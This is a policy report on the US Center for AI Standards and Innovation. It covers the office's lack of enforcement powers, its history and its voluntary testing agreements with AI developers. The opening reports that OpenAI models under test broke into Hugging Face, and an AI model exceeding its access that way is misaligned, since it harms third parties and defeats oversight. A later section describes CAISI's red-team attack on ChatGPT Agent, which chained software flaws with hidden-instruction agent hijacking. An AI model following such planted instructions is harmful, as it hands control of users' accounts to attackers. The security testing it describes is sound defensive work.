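# CAISI in a US AI incident: voluntary agreements without enforcement powers

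## What CAISI is and what an enforcement power would be

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Its staff try to find out, for instance, how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Developers voluntarily give CAISI access to their models. That may be enough for testing, but it isn't enough when a model causes harm, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although CAISI knows more about such models than any other federal office, it has no authority over the companies that run them. It can ask a company for records or suggest that it switch something off, but the company can refuse.

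### A small office in a measurement laboratory

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It ordinarily maintains national measurement standards and develops the calibration and testing methods that let manufacturers trust their gauges. The President appoints NIST's director, subject to Senate confirmation. The current director is Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed in May 2026, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a July budget hearing.

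CAISI, an office inside NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It was CAISI throughout the events of summer 2026, but by late 2026 NIST had renamed it again on its website, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers fear that this will politicise its findings and others hope that it will bring prominence and money, but neither outcome would give CAISI legal authority over a company.

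CAISI is also very small. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about half of one percent of NIST's $1.85 billion. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the year's total to about $15 million, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times that total and more than three times the staff.

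By the early 2010s NIST was describing itself, accurately, as a "non-regulatory federal agency". IEEE's *NIST*, a profile by the engineers' professional association, says that NIST does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards. It writes the standards, and other bodies decide whether anyone has to follow them. IEEE's *Nist Standards* notes that some statutes make NIST standards compulsory for federal agencies, while states and private organisations mostly adopt them by choice. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures doing something similar for AI by writing laws that point developers toward NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A document that NIST wrote as voluntary can therefore become part of a legal requirement, but the requirement's force comes from the legislature, and NIST gains no power over the company.

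### What the statutes authorise

Congress set out NIST's job in 15 U.S.C. 272, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024). The section establishes a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" within the Commerce Department and lists thirteen functions and thirty-two supporting activities. The verbs mostly describe helping, such as assist, develop, facilitate, coordinate and advise. NIST may work out methods for testing systems, study computer systems, and advise government and industry on technical problems. It may also enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements, the kind of authority it needs to make an agreement with an AI developer. The list includes investigating in two places, one concerning radiation and the other the fire resistance of building materials.

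The phrase that looks broadest allows the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the purposes of the chapter. It almost certainly does not cover an order to an AI company. American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and a court would be unlikely to find a power to issue subpoenas or fines in a general clause about running a laboratory. The catch-all at the end of the list does not provide that power either, because it covers only activities "similar to" the ones before it.

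The section's provisions on cyber risks to critical infrastructure come closest to covering security incidents, and Congress wrote them to keep NIST from regulating. NIST may not require companies to use particular products or to design them in a particular way. No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use the information that companies share with NIST for this work to regulate anyone. This restriction on using shared information applies only to the cyber-risk work and leaves every existing duty to report in place.

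The AI provisions date from January 2021 and are in section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under them, NIST supports technical standards for trustworthy AI, maintains a voluntary risk management framework, and writes guidance for voluntary data sharing between companies, research centres and agencies. An August 2022 amendment added testbeds, where NIST may examine the conditions that lead AI systems to fail, malfunction or come under attack. This is the closest the section comes to addressing accidents. NIST could perhaps use a testbed to reproduce what went wrong at a company if the company shared the details, which the section does not require it to do.

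Neither section mentions CAISI, and no other statute establishes it. U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI by announcement, and a later secretary could reorganise it again in much the same way. Congress has funded the office without giving it a charter. The explanatory statement to the fiscal 2026 spending law, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes, directs the $10 million through CAISI "to advance AI research, standards, and testing".

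Members of Congress have tried to give CAISI a charter. Four senators from both parties introduced a bill to do so on February 26, 2026, MeriTalk reported, and an earlier version had cleared a Senate committee in 2024. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for its own bill on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

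The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish CAISI by law, under yet another name, for five years and with $20 million a year. Its director would measure risks, evaluate frontier models under voluntary agreements, and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. However, the bill withholds from the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Passing it would have given CAISI a firmer legal basis but still no power to compel anyone. A broader House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI what the Institute for Law & AI calls a "quasi-regulatory role" and move it out of NIST.

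### Five powers

"Enforcement power" can mean several things, and an agency may have some of them without the others. Five matter after an AI incident.

1. The power to be notified. The company must report the event within a set time, as an airline must tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately when one of its planes crashes.
2. The power to compel records and testimony, as when the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenas a trading firm's emails and questions its staff under oath.
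3. The power to inspect, or to obtain the thing itself. A Food and Drug Administration inspector can enter a drug factory and take samples away. The equivalent for AI is access to the model that caused the harm, in the same version and with the same tools.
4. The power to order a stop, which the Federal Aviation Administration used in March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.
5. The power to penalise, as when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) fines a carmaker for reporting a defect late.

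The test in each case is what happens if the company declines. If a developer phones CAISI on the first morning of an incident and sends over its logs, that does not show that CAISI could have required the call or the logs. A cooperative company and a company under legal compulsion may do exactly the same things for the first few days, until the agency wants something that the company would rather keep.

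The powers also differ in when they are needed. Notification comes first, because an agency that does not know about an incident cannot use any of its other powers. Access to records comes soon after, since records are most of the evidence for an AI system: what instructions the model had, what commands it ran, and which machines it reached. A stop order is urgent only if the model is still running or could start again. It also has to cover internal deployment, when only the developer is using the model, because a model can do damage then and a power to block public release would not stop it. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, a House bill of July 2026 would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's internal use as well. Penalties matter least on the first day, but without some sanction, compliance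 with the other four powers would in effect be voluntary.

An agency can do a great deal with only some of these powers. The NTSB can demand evidence and examine wreckage, but it cannot ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to follow them. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST teams can similarly enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena evidence. A non-regulatory agency can therefore, in principle, have compulsory fact-finding powers, but Congress would have to grant them for AI, as it did for buildings.

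The Commerce Department has powers that CAISI lacks. For example, it controls exports, and in 2026 it used that authority against two models from the developer Anthropic. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision. CAISI is in the same department as officials who can issue orders, but it cannot issue them itself, and those officials may not consult it.

### Testing before release and responding after harm

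CAISI mostly evaluates AI systems. NIST's page on the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and assessments of foreign systems among its tasks. The page lists no duty to respond when a model causes harm.

Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it, is cooperative. The developer chooses the timing, provides access and explains how the system works. The testers measure what the model could do if misused and report their results. At this stage nobody has been hurt, and the developer has its own reasons to want the results.

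After an incident, investigators need to know what the model did, whether it has stopped, who else is affected, and who has to act. Good test results from the month before may help them guess at the answers, but they cannot replace the logs, which are on the company's computers. The company's interests have also changed, because it may now face lawsuits from whoever was harmed, and its lawyers will want to read everything before the company shares it. Voluntary cooperation is therefore likely to be weakest when the government needs it most, although a company that fears for its reputation may still decide to be open.

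The Associated Press report on ABC News compares AI testing with car safety. NHTSA crashes cars into walls with test dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Congress gave it both jobs, testing cars and regulating them. Running the crash laboratory makes NHTSA's engineers good at judging cars, but the agency's power to set binding standards and order recalls comes from statutes, not from that expertise. Without the statutes, the engineers would know just as much, but a carmaker could ignore them. CAISI is in roughly that position. It is worse off in one respect, because it can't buy an unreleased model the way NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer.

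Making the tests compulsory would not close the gap by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation of every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without the evaluation. Such a law would give CAISI a form of the third power, access to the model, but not the fourth.

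CAISI's expertise could still help in an emergency. Its staff could tell another agency which records to ask for, or whether a company's explanation is plausible, and section 272 allows NIST to give that kind of advice. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is "legally obliged to listen to them". The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers but seems to have more influence, through bigger budgets and close ties to agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. An office without authority can only influence people who are willing to listen, and that willingness is hard to count on in the first days of a crisis.

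One argument for keeping testing and enforcement separate is that developers may show a tester more if they know it cannot punish them for what it finds. The U.S. House bill seems to reflect this reasoning, since it would forbid any level of government from using what a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. This trade-off is reasonable for routine testing, but it could become awkward after an incident, because the people who understood the model best might hold information that the officials with power to act could not use.

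## From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, 2023 to July 2025

From January 2024 to January 2025, the Commerce Department could require the largest AI developers to report on their work. This was the closest thing the federal government had to mandatory disclosure about frontier models. The department's export control bureau held this power, not the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The power covered how companies trained and tested their models but did not cover accidents.

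### The 2023 order and the new institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance, including a supplement on generative AI for its Risk Management Framework and another for its guide to secure software development. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It had to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help provide environments for testing.

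Although Section 4.1 does not mention an institute, the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The institute's job was to understand and define the risks of AI and to offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models.

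Section 4.1 did not let NIST demand models or test results from anyone, and it gave NIST no role in responding to accidents. The order mentioned incident response in section 4.3, which directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board of outside experts that would advise the department and operators of critical infrastructure on security and on responding to incidents involving AI.

### The duty to report

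Section 4.2 was the compulsory part of the order. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct parts of private industry for national defence. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

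Each company had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done about them

Until NIST published its red-teaming guidance, the third item had to include any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

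The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that zero to fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters, and that "all or virtually all" models then in use fell below the training threshold.

The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also administers export controls. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later the White House announced that it had used the Act to "compel" developers to report, as Norman-Diamond (2024) wrote for Fox News. NIST was responsible for writing the guidance for the tests, while BIS collected the results. It is unclear how much of the results the institute saw. Little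 is publicly known about how these confidential exchanges worked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press story.

In September 2024 BIS proposed replacing the one-off survey with a permanent reporting requirement, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, with seven more days for each round of clarification. The questions would have to cover the topics in the order but could go beyond them.

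The proposed rule would have been a poor way for BIS to learn of accidents. Suppose a model had caused damage on July 16, the day after a quarterly deadline. The company's next notice would have been due on October 15, and it would have listed training runs and clusters, not accidents. If BIS had asked about the damage that same day, the company could have answered as late as November 14, four months after the event. No topic in the proposed rule mentions incidents. The closest is a catch-all for "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which would have let BIS ask about an accident it already knew about.

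The statute behind the rule is much stronger. Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Compelling records and inspecting are the second and third of the five powers that matter after an incident. Presidents had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS. It is doubtful that BIS could have used it to investigate a single accident, because section 705 exists to help the government administer the Act and study the country's industrial base. It also does not let the government order a company to switch a model off.

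Even so, companies that ignored the rule could face civil and criminal penalties, Bullock (2024) noted in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. But under their voluntary commitments, Bullock wrote, they had to share only "whatever information they want to share, whenever they want to share it".

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Act should not be used outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Bullock conceded that this use of the Act was novel, since governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries. But Bullock thought it was lawful. The Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used it for non-military purposes, such as supplying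 natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The developers were the most likely to sue but showed no wish to. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use it, but neither objected to mandatory reporting itself.

Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) highlighted the loss of the duty to share safety test results before a model's release. Agencies had already carried out much of the rest of the order, so this duty was one of the few parts that the revocation still affected. The reports Biden wanted had been written and would stay available regardless,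 as Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the Associated Press.

The proposed rule lost its basis too. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as unfinished in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and BIS does not appear to have completed it afterwards. The Defense Production Act itself had not changed. Congress had last renewed it until September 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, so Trump could have imposed a similar duty with a new order for at least the first eight months of his term, but he chose not to.

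### A new name in June 2025

The institute continued after the order ended, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Press reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired staff, including some at the institute.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. At an awards evening in Washington that day, he described the new centre as somewhere "people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), an account by the event's host, Washington AI Network. He said companies would want somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, then added, "And we're not going to regulate it." ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reprints that remark from the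 trade paper Deadline.

This changed nothing legally, because the institute had never had the power to regulate models either. But companies learned what to expect from the department. Even if CAISI's staff wanted more authority, the cabinet secretary above them had just said publicly that they would not use any.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the six tasks that make up CAISI's full remit. The table compares them with the tasks that section 4.1 of the 2023 order assigned to NIST.

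| Subject | NIST's tasks under the 2023 order | CAISI's tasks from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Testing | Benchmarks and guidance for evaluating harmful capabilities | Unclassified evaluations, led by CAISI, of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
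| Red-teaming and testbeds | Procedures for developers; test environments | Not mentioned |
| Access to models | Not mentioned; the institute later signed voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Foreign AI | Not mentioned | Evaluations of adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence; the state of international competition |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |
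| Incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Day-to-day testing changed little. CAISI stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, both of which the new remit described more explicitly than the 2023 order had. The remit no longer included red-teaming guidance or testbeds, although NIST still had statutory authority to run testbeds. It also dropped the word "trustworthy", and the department's statement uses "safety" only as part of the old name.

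The phrase "demonstrable risks" could matter most. It may mean that CAISI should test for things it can measure, which would be sensible for a measurement laboratory. But it could also steer the office away from dangers that nobody has yet seen. Biden's order had included the evasion of human control among the dangers that defined a dual-use model, and it had asked for test results on self-replication. The new list names neither. The words "such as" meant CAISI could still have tested for both, but a small office tends to put its listed tasks first.

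Unlike the other tasks, the one on foreign regulation makes CAISI an advocate for American AI companies in dealings with other governments, while it also tests those companies' products for dangers. NIST has long promoted American industry, so combining these roles is less odd there than it would be at a regulator, but it could still make foreign governments less likely to trust CAISI's findings.

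### Looking for an incident duty

None of the six tasks mentions incidents, investigations or emergencies. Two passages come close enough to be worth testing.

The first makes CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government", but only for testing and collaborative research. It includes no provision for developers to report anything, or for CAISI to have anyone on call, warn victims or notify another agency. A developer whose model had just broken into somebody else's network might still reasonably conclude from the wording that it should call CAISI.

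Under the second, CAISI is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations and assessments. These contacts would be useful in an emergency, and staff who already knew each other from joint tests would probably work together faster. But the remit does not assign the job of deciding who leads after an accident and who informs whom.

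CAISI could still have been useful under this remit, because "evaluations and assessments" is broad enough to cover studying a model after it has caused harm, if the developer agreed to hand it over. But CAISI had no instruction to do this, and so no particular reason to prepare. The renaming was not to blame, since the 2023 order had not given NIST such an instruction either.

### Supporters and critics

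Supporters stressed continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The trade publication MeriTalk also took Lutnick to mean that the office would put more weight on innovation without abandoning safety.

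On June 4, however, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School pointed to a contradiction in the announcement (Carvao, 2025). Lutnick complained that earlier governments used national security as a cover for regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". A month later, Carvao went further and called the new name a sign of a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

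MacKenzie was right about the work, as the list of tasks bears out, and Carvao about the priorities. The contradiction Carvao found matters in practice because the announcement did not indicate what would happen if a CAISI test showed that a model fell short of national security standards. The developer could fix the problem or release the model anyway. The argument about the name hardly touched on emergencies.

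### The AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later, on July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which did mention AI incidents. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. Sixteen of the plan's recommended actions name CAISI.

Most of them extend the June remit. CAISI would work with developers to lead evaluations of their frontier models for national security risks, and would also lead evaluations of adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure. It would study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. Elsewhere it would assist larger agencies with work such as a defence research programme on interpretability and control (understanding what happens inside a model and keeping it within limits), security standards for data centres, and gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects. It would also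 help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

The plan's short section on incident response starts from the idea that AI systems may fail and that the government should limit the damage to critical services. Two of its recommendations involve CAISI.

The first task is preparation. NIST, including CAISI, would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, frameworks and equipment suited to AI. The plan's example is "fly-away kits", the packed gear that a team takes to the site of a cyberattack. This would make CAISI a supplier to response teams, but the plan does not give CAISI a team of its own or say which agency would send one to an AI company.

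The second would require federal agencies' chief information security officers to consult CAISI, among others, when AI is involved in an incident. The plan would add this requirement to the playbooks that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, publishes for federal agencies to follow when attackers get into their systems. Nothing else in the June remit or the plan would require anyone to talk to CAISI about an incident. The duty would fall on federal officials, so it would not cover a private developer whose model had attacked another private company.

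The plan's section on critical infrastructure separately recommends creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to circulate warnings about threats to AI security. Homeland Security would lead it, with CAISI's help. Existing centres of this kind, such as those in banking and electricity, depend mainly on members sharing information voluntarily, and the plan does not propose making sharing compulsory for AI.

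Specialists welcomed these recommendations. The Institute for Law & AI listed the call for incident response capacity among the plan's strengths, arguing that governments need to plan for an AI emergency in advance. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, had earlier argued that the government needed a "nervous system" for AI threats, and he looked forward to seeing the plan's version built. But the plan only made recommendations. It set no deadlines for CAISI's two incident response tasks and provided no new money or legal powers. The rule that had come closest to making developers tell the government about their models had by then been defunct for six months.

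## How the voluntary agreements work, August 2024 to May 2026

After President Trump revoked the duty to report in January 2025, CAISI's agreements with developers became the federal government's main way of examining a frontier model before the public could use it. By May 2026 five companies had signed one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither CAISI nor the companies have published the agreements, so outsiders have to rely on press releases, officials' remarks, and the companies' own accounts of the testing.

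### The 2024 memoranda

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do, usually without creating duties that a court would enforce. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these two as not legally binding.

The office would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST did not say which models counted as "major" or how long before release the access would begin.

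Three weeks later, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the press release specified no consequences for a company that disregarded the test results. The release also didn't define which findings would require action. There was already some reason to doubt that signing an agreement would ensure compliance. Leading labs had made a similar pledge to the British institute in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but Haven could not establish whether OpenAI had let the institute test anything before launch.

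### The 2026 agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", but nobody has explained what the update changed.

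The 2026 announcement describes the tests in more detail than the 2024 one. According to it, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because a commercial model usually refuses to write attack code, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST does not explain why, but a realistic test of whether a model could help with a weapon may contain secrets. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government national security experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI therefore had working contacts across the government by spring 2026, at least for testing.

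Microsoft described its deal in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company wrote that it and NIST would develop better methods for adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways of failing. They would share datasets and workflows so that others could reproduce the tests. Microsoft compared this to checking that airbags, seatbelts and brakes work. It didn't mention what either side would do after an AI incident.

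For a few days in May, the public could not easily find the government's description of its main programme for testing frontier AI. On May 11 the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error page, and later to CAISI's general website, Rozen reported for Reuters. The department did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. CAISI's site did not then include the specifics of the arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. NIST's announcement is available on its website, and there is no sign that the removal affected the agreements.

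NIST's statute allows it to make voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI lacks a legal basis only for insisting on access when a developer says no, so an earlier article in The Next Web goes too far in describing the arrangement as having "no legal basis".

### Published and unpublished terms

The table sets out what CAISI and the companies have disclosed about each term.

| Term | Public | Unpublished |
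|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic; "agreements" with the other three | The full text of all five |
| Access before release | CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them | Which models qualify, and how early access starts |
| Access after release | CAISI can assess released models | How long access lasts, and whether it covers every update |
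| Reduced safeguards | Developers frequently supply such models | Whether they have to |
| Classified testing | The agreements support it | Which tests, and how much the developer learns of the results |
| Internal deployment | CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased | Whether a developer must offer a model that only its own staff use |
| Confidentiality | No specific terms | Who may see the results, and whether CAISI may warn outsiders |
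| Exit | No specific terms | Notice periods, and what happens to unfinished tests |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Whether the full text contains one |

This secrecy is normal in the industry. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. But a government can publish more than CAISI has. The UK government put its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* online, including the sentence that makes it voluntary and not legally binding. The memorandum covers the wider relationship between Britain and OpenAI and isn't a testing contract, but it lets the public read what the two sides promised each other about sharing technical information. That isn't possible with the American agreements.

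The confidentiality terms, which outsiders have not seen, could matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose CAISI tested a model and found that the model could break into a widely used cloud service. CAISI would presumably tell the model's developer, as it has done with other flaws. The confidentiality terms may determine whether it could also tell the cloud service, and how soon.

Another weakness is that developers often make substantial changes to their systems without first giving outside testers a chance to reassess the risks, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes. An evaluation covers one version of a model with one set of tools. If the developer later connects the model to the internet or lets it run for days instead of minutes, the earlier result may be a poor guide to its behavior.

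Neither NIST announcement mentions a duty to report incidents. The closest references in the 2026 text are to "information-sharing" and assessment after deployment. A developer could use either to tell CAISI about an accident and invite it to examine the model. But both concern testing and research, and NIST doesn't describe either as obliging developers to contact CAISI.

The unpublished text may contain a promise to report. Such a promise would be useful, because companies often keep promises that nobody can enforce, and staff on both sides would know whom to call. But if the memoranda are non-binding, CAISI could not hold a company to it. CAISI could only ask again, complain to the company's executives, or find an agency with more authority, all of which it could do without the promise.

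### One evaluation, from access to repair

The best-documented example of the agreements in practice is CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer for a user. It can browse websites, fill in forms and use accounts the user has logged into, so anyone who takes control of it may get into those accounts too.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave CAISI early access to an AI agent. A team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents used that access to learn the system's architecture, then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, would have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

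The team first thought that other protections in OpenAI's design made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later found a way past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

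CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

A 50 percent success rate is high for an attack of this kind, since a criminal could try it on many users and need only some attempts to work. A reviewer who looked only at the software, or only at the model's behaviour, might well have dismissed the flaws as harmless. This was good work by a small office, and a legal order probably would not have produced a faster repair.

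The case is less encouraging as a guide to emergencies. The team attacked a product already on the market, so its users may have been exposed for a time, though OpenAI did not report that anyone had exploited the flaws. OpenAI also had good reason to act quickly, because the flaws threatened its own customers and engineers could fix them without withdrawing the product. The case gives little idea of what a company would do if it disagreed with an expensive recommendation from CAISI, such as taking a popular model offline for a month.

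Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI. CAISI's account, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), is three paragraphs long. It confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security problems, but it gives no success rate or repair time and refers readers to the companies' blogs for specifics. OpenAI's version is unflattering in places, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but the company decided how much the public would read about a government evaluation.

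### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Some news coverage wrongly describes these as 40 *published* evaluations. NIST wrote "completed", as did James in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The figure is hard to interpret. NIST did not break it down by company or separate tests before release from tests afterwards. It also did not explain what counts as one evaluation, so it may have counted several rounds of testing on the same model separately. Still, 40 is a lot for an office of CAISI's size, so the companies seem to have been supplying models regularly.

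Since the renaming, CAISI's published evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish these evaluations, as NIST explained when it released one comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI has also published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of Kimi K2 Thinking, from China's Moonshot AI. It has no similar instruction to publish its findings on unreleased American models, and the developers would probably object if it published them.

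These reports still contain some information about American models, because CAISI uses those models for comparison. One example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes released on July 23. They tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled to measure the models' maximum capabilities. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models got to 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, those American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

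The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a path deliberately left for the attacker to find, so the results do not translate directly to real companies. They do illustrate what CAISI gets from the agreements, because an ordinary customer testing the public versions would have run into the safeguards and reached a lower estimate of what these models could do.

### Why companies sign

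No law penalises a company for refusing, but companies have several reasons to agree. The simplest is that the testing is useful to them. CAISI's experts attack a developer's systems and report the flaws privately. Microsoft wrote that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only government institutions and their partner agencies have. A developer can hire excellent hackers, but it can't easily hire people who know what foreign intelligence services are currently trying. The British AI Security Institute similarly says that its work helps governments understand the risks and helps developers make their systems more secure.

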